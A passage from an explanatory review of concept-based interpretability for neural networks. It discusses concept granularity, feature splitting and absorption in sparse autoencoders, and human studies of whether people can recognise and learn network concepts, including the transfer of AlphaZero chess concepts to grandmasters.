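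| White cat | 40 | 38 | 38 / 102 = 0.37 |

"Animal" covers most of the neuron's activity but also many places where the neuron is inactive. "White cat" is nearly always right where it applies but misses most of the activity. "Cat" has the best balance, so the software selects it if the user has supplied all three levels.

Choosing by IoU thus gives the level that matches the neuron best, even if people would find another easier to understand. The best match may still be poor. For 512 neurons in a model trained to recognise places, the average IoU of the chosen formulas was between 0.08 and 0.21, depending on how strongly the neurons were active. Formulas based on human labels scored about the same. At values this low, the concept and the neuron overlap in only a small part of the total area they cover, so even a well-chosen level describes the neuron only roughly.

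La Rosa and Gilpin also asked people to rate the descriptions, including whether a concept's level of detail matched what they saw in the highlighted parts of the photos. This is a more direct check of granularity than IoU, but it measures whether a level seems to fit, not whether it helps anyone predict the model's behaviour.

### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of features from a dictionary. The dictionary may contain thousands of features, but only a few should be active for any one input. The dictionary's size partly determines how coarse or fine the concepts are. In March 2026, MIT News described a concept bottleneck model whose concepts come from a sparse autoencoder.

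No one specifies how broad a sparse autoencoder's features should be. Training favours features that reproduce the model's internal numbers accurately with only a few features active at a time. This can split a broad concept into narrower ones.

Suppose a model represents each of 100 bird photos with two numbers. The first indicates a bird, and the second indicates sparrow markings. The 40 photos of sparrows get (10, 2), and the other 60 get (10, 0).

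| Features in the dictionary | Active features per photo | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" (10, 0) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| "Bird" (10, 0) and "sparrow markings" (0, 2) | 1.4 | 0 |
| "Other birds" (10, 0) and "sparrow" (10, 2) | 1.0 | 0 |

With a single feature, the autoencoder reproduces sparrows slightly wrongly. A second feature can remove the error by representing either the markings alone, so that each sparrow requires two active features, or a whole sparrow, so that each photo requires only one. Training that penalises active features therefore favours a separate "sparrow" feature.

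As the dictionary grows, a feature for birds can split into features for ducks, gulls and individual species, which researchers call feature splitting. This can reveal distinctions missing from a smaller dictionary, but it may leave no single feature for "bird". Someone who wants to know whether the model uses the general concept then has to find and combine many narrow ones. Larger dictionaries can make each concept more specific without lengthening the explanation of one photo.

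The last row of the table also shows a less obvious problem that researchers call feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one. Someone who inspects the photos that activate the feature (10, 0) will see ducks, gulls and robins, and will probably name the feature "bird". But it stays inactive for every sparrow, because the "sparrow" feature already includes the information that a sparrow is a bird.

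Absorption is more misleading than a clean split because the name "bird" hides the exception. A reader who sees a photo of a sparrow with "bird" marked as absent might conclude that the model failed to recognise the bird. Someone who tests the model by switching off the "bird" feature would see no effect on sparrows, and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores whether they are birds. The exception here affects 40% of the photos, and a rarer one would be harder to notice.

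Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka dictionaries, are a response to this problem. Researchers train one large dictionary whose first features also form a smaller dictionary, which has to reproduce the model's activations reasonably well on its own. The large dictionary can contain several of these smaller ones, each nested inside the next. The early features have to cover many inputs without help from the later ones, which tends to keep them general, while later features can add details.

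In the sparrow example, suppose the smaller dictionary contains only the feature (10, 0). If that feature is active for all birds, the average squared error of the smaller dictionary is 1.6, because only the sparrows' markings are missing. If the feature is inactive for sparrows, the smaller dictionary reproduces nothing for them. The squared error for each sparrow is then 10² + 2² = 104, and the average over all photos is 41.6.

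Nested training counts this error as well as the error of the full dictionary. Absorption would therefore add 40 to the total error while reducing the number of active features by only 0.4 per photo. It would lower the training loss only if the penalty for each active feature were above 100. With any smaller penalty, training would favour a general "bird" feature and a separate one for the sparrow's markings.

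This solution makes some explanations longer. For example, describing a sparrow now takes two active features instead of one. Readers get a "bird" concept that means what its name suggests, but they have more entries to check. If a method allows only a fixed number of active features, general features may also displace more specific ones that could have reproduced the input more accurately.

A nested dictionary could let people choose the level of detail, with "bird" for most readers and the sparrow's markings for a birdwatcher. However, the order of the features reflects how much they reduce reconstruction error across the training data, so the early features may not match the basic level that people use. A common background could come before "bird" because it appears in more photos. Reconstruction error and the number of active features are automatic scores, and neither measures whether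 readers would recognise the early features more easily or learn more from the later ones.

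## Whether people can recognise and learn the concepts

Researchers test machine and human learnability in much the same way, by giving a learner examples of a concept and checking how well it handles new cases. The machine learner is a simple classifier that works from a network's internal numbers, while the human learner looks at pictures or reads texts.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

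Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a logistic regression to detect each labelled concept from the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. They then compared how well these regressions detect the concepts with how well a model detects the classes that the concepts are supposed to explain.

Their measure starts from average precision. The classifier ranks all the photos by how likely they are to contain, say, a toilet. Each photo that does contain one gets a score, which is the share of photos with toilets among those ranked up to and including it. Average precision is the average of these scores. If the only three photos with toilets rank first, second and sixth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/6)/3 ≈ 83%.

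Rare concepts get lower scores because more photos lack the concept and can be wrongly flagged. Suppose a classifier finds half the photos with a concept and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 200 photos out of 1,000 contain the concept, 100 of the 108 flagged photos are correct, or 93%. If only 10 photos out of 3,650 contain it, 5 of about 41 are correct, or 12%. Normalised average precision corrects for this by treating every concept as equally common. Ramaswamy and colleagues set the assumed frequency at 1 in 365 for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds, to match the number of classes.

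| | Median for concepts | Median for classes | Approximate score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% | 0.5% |

The scene concepts' score of 7.6% is far above guessing, so the detectors have learned something, but the typical concept is much harder to detect than the typical class.

For "bathroom", for example, the explanation method Interpretable Basis Decomposition gave the most weight to toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. These concepts all scored lower than the class (43.3%), ranging from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door. For "water park", roller coaster (73.0%), hot tub (59.1%) and playground (44.9%) all scored higher than the class (38.3%). In a random sample of ten scenes, every explanation included at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene.

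An explanation that includes a bathtub implies that the model detects the bathtub and uses it to recognise the bathroom. If the bathtub is harder to detect than the bathroom, the model may well recognise the room some other way, and the bathtub may appear in the explanation only because bathrooms tend to contain one. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

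The rule is probably too strict, because a model can combine several weak signals into a strong one. Suppose a model looks for five features of a bathroom, detects each correctly 70% of the time, and makes its errors independently. If it goes with the majority, it will classify the room correctly 84% of the time. The model relies on all five features, even though each is harder to detect than the class.

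The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network is trained to recognise them. Each concept has only a simple classifier on top of a network trained for something else. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a scene-trained network and found no significant difference. This answers only part of the objection, because the concepts still had no network trained to detect them.

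Faulty labels could also lower the bird scores. Bogani and colleagues point out that the bird dataset assigns concepts to whole species, so a photo of a bird from behind can be labelled "striped breast" even though neither a person nor a model could detect the stripes in it.

These scores don't measure how well people recognise the concepts. The classifier's 9.6% for screen door is the same whether or not a person has ever seen one. Small or partly hidden objects may be hard for both people and machines, but the human study in the same paper reports only average recall, which fell as the list grew. Comparing people's recall for each concept with the classifier's score would show how closely the two are related.

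The email model used by Bogani and colleagues includes the concept "attachment interaction", which means that an email encourages the reader to open or download an attached file. Most people could presumably spot this, but in a test on 1,000 emails, the model found only 7% of the 67 emails labelled with the concept. One likely reason is that it had only 50 examples to learn from.

### Learning a group from examples or from words

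Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) directly tested whether people can learn the concepts that networks form, in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. They studied two networks, SeLa and MoCo, that had learned from ImageNet photos without labels. SeLa sorts photos into 3,000 groups by itself, and the researchers used a standard clustering method to form 3,000 groups from MoCo's numerical representations of the photos. No one had specified what the groups should mean, so it was unclear whether people could make sense of them.

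Each participant saw ten photos from one group and two new photos, and chose which of the new photos belonged to the group. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In the easier version, the wrong photo was a random photo from outside the group. In the harder version, it came from the most similar other group.

The researchers then replaced the ten example photos with a short description and kept the same choices. A person wrote one set of descriptions, and software produced the other by captioning every photo in a group and picking the caption most typical of the group and least typical of the rest. More than 25,000 people on Mechanical Turk took part. For the description tests, the researchers limited each person to one question per group per day so that people wouldn't learn the group from the questions.

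They sorted the groups by purity, which measures how closely a group matches one of ImageNet's own labels:

purity = 1 − (spread of labels in the group / largest possible spread)

Spread is measured here as entropy. Purity is 1 if all the photos in a group have the same label and 0 if they are spread evenly over all 1,000 labels. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the lowest, a middle and the highest range of purity. Each figure for SeLa and MoCo comes from ten groups and about 600 answers.

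| Network and purity | Examples, random alternative | Examples, similar alternative | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| SeLa, 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| MoCo, 0.6–0.7 | 98.8% | 64.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
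| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| ImageNet's own classes | 99.0% | – | 95.6% (class name) | – |

From ten photos, people learned most of the groups, including many that don't match any ImageNet label. For example, one SeLa group contains beach volleyball, while ImageNet has only "volleyball". A list of ready-made labels would therefore miss some concepts that people could easily learn.

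But people did far worse when the alternative was similar. Averaged over all the purity ranges, accuracy fell from about 94% to 65% for SeLa and from 97% to 64% for MoCo. If people either knew the answer or guessed, 65% correct means they knew it only about 30% of the time. Laina and colleagues suspect that 3,000 groups are too many and that the networks split natural categories into fragments.

How easily people learn a concept depends on what they have to distinguish it from. If an explanation lists "volleyball" and "kitchen", people need only a rough understanding of each to tell them apart, but they need a much finer understanding if it lists two kinds of volleyball scene. Methods with large vocabularies often produce such similar pairs.

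Descriptions usually worked almost as well as examples, but for the groups with the lowest purity, either could work better. For SeLa, people did 12 points better with a human-written description than with ten photos. Some of these groups contained blurry or grainy pictures, and the words "low quality photo" convey this more clearly than photos of ten unrelated things. For MoCo, people did 11 points worse with the human-written description, perhaps because it covered only part of a mixed group.

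Even for ImageNet's own classes, showing people ten photos worked slightly better than giving them the name. Some people may not have known the names, which would be a reason to show a few example images beside any unfamiliar concept.

The study shows that people can learn groups that networks form, but not that the networks use those groups to make decisions. The groups also consisted of whole photos, whereas most concepts in explanations are parts of a photo.

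### Matching and describing parts of a photo

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested people on object parts. A language model first proposes visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak". An image-segmentation model then searches photos of the class for each attribute. The method keeps the attributes that the model finds in at least 15% of the photos and that cover enough of the object.

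Fifty-eight people each judged 15 examples from ConEx and two older methods, ACE and MCD. Much as in the study by Grobrügge and colleagues, they matched a highlighted part of a photo to one of five concepts and described the concepts they recognised. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
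| Highlighted concept matched correctly | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of different people's words for one concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of words for different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The last two rows help to explain the first two. People recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's but matched fewer of them, because they described different MCD concepts in similar words. Grobrügge and colleagues found the same problem, with participants matching only 31% of MCD's regions correctly. The two studies agree closely on MCD, which is fairly convincing evidence that its concepts are hard to tell apart. They agree less on ACE, at 58% in this study and 43% in Grobrügge and colleagues' study.

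ConEx's advantage is to be expected, because its concepts start out as words for visible things and the method drops those that the segmentation model can't find. MCD finds its concepts in the network's internal numbers, so they may not match any word. ConEx may be easier to understand partly because it leaves out anything the network uses that people have no word for.

Participants could choose up to three of the five candidates or none, so the matching scores are hard to compare with a fixed chance rate. The task also highlighted the concept's location. Finding a yellow beak could be harder without a highlight, which is how people had to find objects in the 32-concept study.

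In a separate test, people rated sets of ConEx concepts at 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class. The test did not compare ConEx with another method, so it provides little evidence on whether ConEx is better.

Human tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built such a test into the training of a text classifier with 20 concepts:

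1. One language model reads ten texts in which a concept is strongly active and summarises what the concept means.
2. Another language model gets only the summary and highlights the relevant words in up to 100 new texts.
3. Training penalises the classifier for differences between these highlights and the words that actually activated the concept, with larger penalties for more important concepts.

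The test resembles Laina and colleagues' test with descriptions, except that machines both write and read the descriptions. It can identify concepts that nobody could put into words. But a language model can process many more technical terms than most people can, so a concept such as "seborrhoeic keratosis" might pass the test even though an ordinary reader would not understand it.

### Why some categories are harder to learn

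Some categories are hard to learn even when the objects' properties are easy to see. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) studied this in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, using eight objects that differed in three properties, such as colour, shape and size, each with two possible values. They divided the objects into two categories of four, and participants learned from feedback which category each object belonged to.

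There are 70 ways to choose a category of four objects from eight that vary in three properties, but they reduce to six types if it doesn't matter which property plays which role. People found categories defined by one property the easiest to learn. A rule that combined two properties was harder, and the hardest rule required people to consider all three properties of every object.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, proposed a general explanation. He measured the complexity of a category by the length of the shortest logical formula that defines it, counting each mention of a property. Here are four of the six types:

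| Objects in the category | Shortest formula | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Black objects | black | 1 |
| Black circles and white triangles | (black and circle) or (white and triangle) | 4 |
| Objects with at least two of the properties black, circular and large | (black and circle) or (large and (black or circle)) | 5 |
| Objects with one or all three of these properties | (black and ((circle and large) or (triangle and small))) or (white and ((circle and small) or (triangle and large))) | 10 |

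In experiments with 41 types of category, Feldman found that people had more difficulty learning a category as its formula got longer. All four categories in the table contain four objects and use the same three properties, so the difference in difficulty comes from how far a person can compress the rule. The rule for the last category cannot be shortened, so learning it is little easier than memorising its four objects.

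This matters for concepts found by a network, because training doesn't favour concepts that people can describe with short rules. Even a formula with only three terms, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", could be difficult to learn. A person can see at once that something is a dog or a white cat, but may find it hard to work out the rule from a row of example photos that includes some of each.

The length of a formula also depends on the properties a person starts with. A birdwatcher can treat "sparrow" as a single property, so a formula about sparrows can be short. Someone who has to define a sparrow by its beak, back and breast needs a longer formula for the same birds. This fits the finding that experts use more specific categories than novices do.

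Feldman's measure is less useful for concepts without clear yes-or-no properties. "Operational tone" in an email has no obvious formula, and people may disagree about whether it is present. For such concepts, judging each case may be harder than learning the rule.

### Clear and vague concepts in real decisions

Bogani and colleagues used both kinds of concept in two experiments. The model in each experiment used six concepts. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the concepts were partly subjective, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart in photos, and the concepts were visible features, such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

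Two of the researchers who had written the definitions judged which of the six concepts were present in the emails and bird photos. They agreed on 90% of their judgements about the photos but only 74% about the emails. If each concept had been present half the time, two people answering at random would have agreed on 50%. Participants, who hadn't written the definitions, could hardly have done better than the researchers on the emails.

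Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The groups received different amounts of help:

| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could switch on or off | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did not do significantly better overall with either form of concept display than with the label alone. Concepts did help with emails the model got wrong. On those, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

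For birds, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the group with only the label did not. The differences between these three groups were also not significant, so the results don't show that concepts helped more than the label.

The advantage was clearer when Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 of 86 people in the interactive bird group who never used the option to switch concepts. The remaining 56 classified 86% of the birds correctly, significantly more than the 79% in the label-only group (*p* = 0.049).

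This seven-point gap probably overstates the benefit of interaction. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Based on the rounded averages, people who never clicked must have been right about 77% of the time. They had the same information as the group with fixed concepts, which averaged 82%, so they seem to have been less attentive or less able than most.

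Comparing the full groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned most people at random. The interactive group was one point more accurate than the group with fixed concepts. If the option to click helped only the 65% who used it, their average gain was about 1.5 points. Seeing the concepts may also have helped, but the seven-point figure combines both effects with the difference between careful and careless people.

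Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection is possible but doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out people who never clicked didn't improve the interactive group's results as much in the email experiment. Their supplementary results weaken this argument. In the email experiment, the interactive group's odds of a correct answer were about 15% higher than the label-only group's, and about 40% higher once the 31 people who never clicked were left out. The 40% difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it was in the same direction as the result for birds.

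The changes people made to the concepts are better evidence that the bird concepts were easier to recognise than the email concepts. People changed 33% of the bird concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%. People were also more accurate on birds where they changed at least one concept (88%) than on other birds (79%), but for emails, changing a concept made no difference to accuracy.

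The two experiments differed in more than the clarity of the concepts. Most people read emails every day but couldn't name these sparrows. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers and 12% of their bird answers. People who are already confident have less reason to look at concepts, however clear these are. The email model was also poor at detecting some of its concepts, such as attachments, so people may have learned to ignore them. To isolate the effect of clarity, researchers could show the same birds with two sets of concepts, one visible ("striped chest") and one vague ("alert posture").

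The researchers also excluded a much larger share of participants from the bird experiment, 38% compared with 9% for emails, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without help and only nine in the interactive group. Those who remained in the group without help were probably more attentive than average, so the benefit of the model's support may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

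### Whether people improve with practice

If people get better at recognising concepts, a test lasting a few minutes will underestimate how useful an explanation can become. Bogani and colleagues gave no feedback during their experiments, partly to limit learning. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence.

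In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each used a bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", to diagnose ten photos of skin conditions. In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, 14 of them with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Some groups could change the model's concept values with sliders and see whether its advice changed.

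Furby and colleagues report that recall often rose as a person made more changes to a single case, not as they practised from one case to the next. They measured recall on the model's concepts after the person had corrected them, so the score partly reflects what the model had already found. Someone who corrects three missed concepts in a photo raises recall for that photo, but may be no better at finding concepts in the next one.

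With the accurate Blackjack model, recall first fell and then returned to its starting level on cases with four or more changes. That model predicted 99.8% of the concepts correctly, so almost any change would introduce an error. People were probably trying different values to see what would happen, then changing them back.

The number of changes people made over time gives a little more evidence about learning. They made fewer changes as they went on, both with the skin photos and with Blackjack concepts the model had detected correctly. But when the Blackjack model got concepts wrong, people kept making about two changes per case. It seems more likely that they explored the model early on and later concentrated on its errors than that they became bored, because bored people should have stopped correcting mistakes too.

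The evidence is limited, because only 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who had sliders used them, and each group had 13 people. Most people can already read the value of a playing card, so the study also can't show whether someone could learn to recognise "plaque" in a skin photo through practice.

Better recognition didn't reliably lead to better predictions, either. In the skin study, people's changes maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that people tended to change concepts that had little effect on the model's output. Someone can learn to recognise a concept well without knowing how much it affects that output.

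### Concepts that people do not yet have

A network may also use concepts that nobody has a name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess grandmasters such concepts from AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person.

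The researchers represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker lines it had considered. They looked for a direction that used as few of the internal numbers as possible and in which the preferred line scored at least as high as the weaker lines at every step. For plans that aim to prevent something, they reversed the comparison.

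They then filtered the concepts in two ways. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system improved faster at positions of this kind after seeing examples. It also had to be new to people:

novelty = error when rebuilding the concept from human games − error when rebuilding it from AlphaZero's games

A positive score means that patterns in AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than patterns in human games do. The preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that this second filter removed 27% of the concepts that had passed the first.

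Four grandmasters took part, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases:

1. They solved four puzzles for each concept without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and calculations.
3. They solved four new puzzles for each concept.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and the numbers of correct puzzles in the table are calculated from those percentages.

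| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 (46%). All four improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before.

One concept involved improving the position of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted the opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king and later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept before the training and two out of four afterwards.

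The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. The final puzzles were different from the first ones and may have been easier. After a dozen puzzles in which AlphaZero avoided the natural move, the grandmasters may also have started looking for unnatural moves without understanding any particular concept.

The researchers could have tested this with the same players, because different players studied different concepts. Each player could also have solved final puzzles for concepts that only the others had studied. A larger improvement on the concepts they had studied themselves would have been good evidence of learning.

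The scoring may also have missed some learning. In the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as wrong. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* suggests that they may have learned the idea but trusted their usual strategies more. It also warns that the teachability filter relied on an AI learner, and what is easy for an AI to learn may differ from what is easy for people.

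Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but that description would not tell a player which move to make. An explanation that used this concept would have to teach it with worked examples. The grandmasters needed several examples for each concept, and most readers lack their skill and time.
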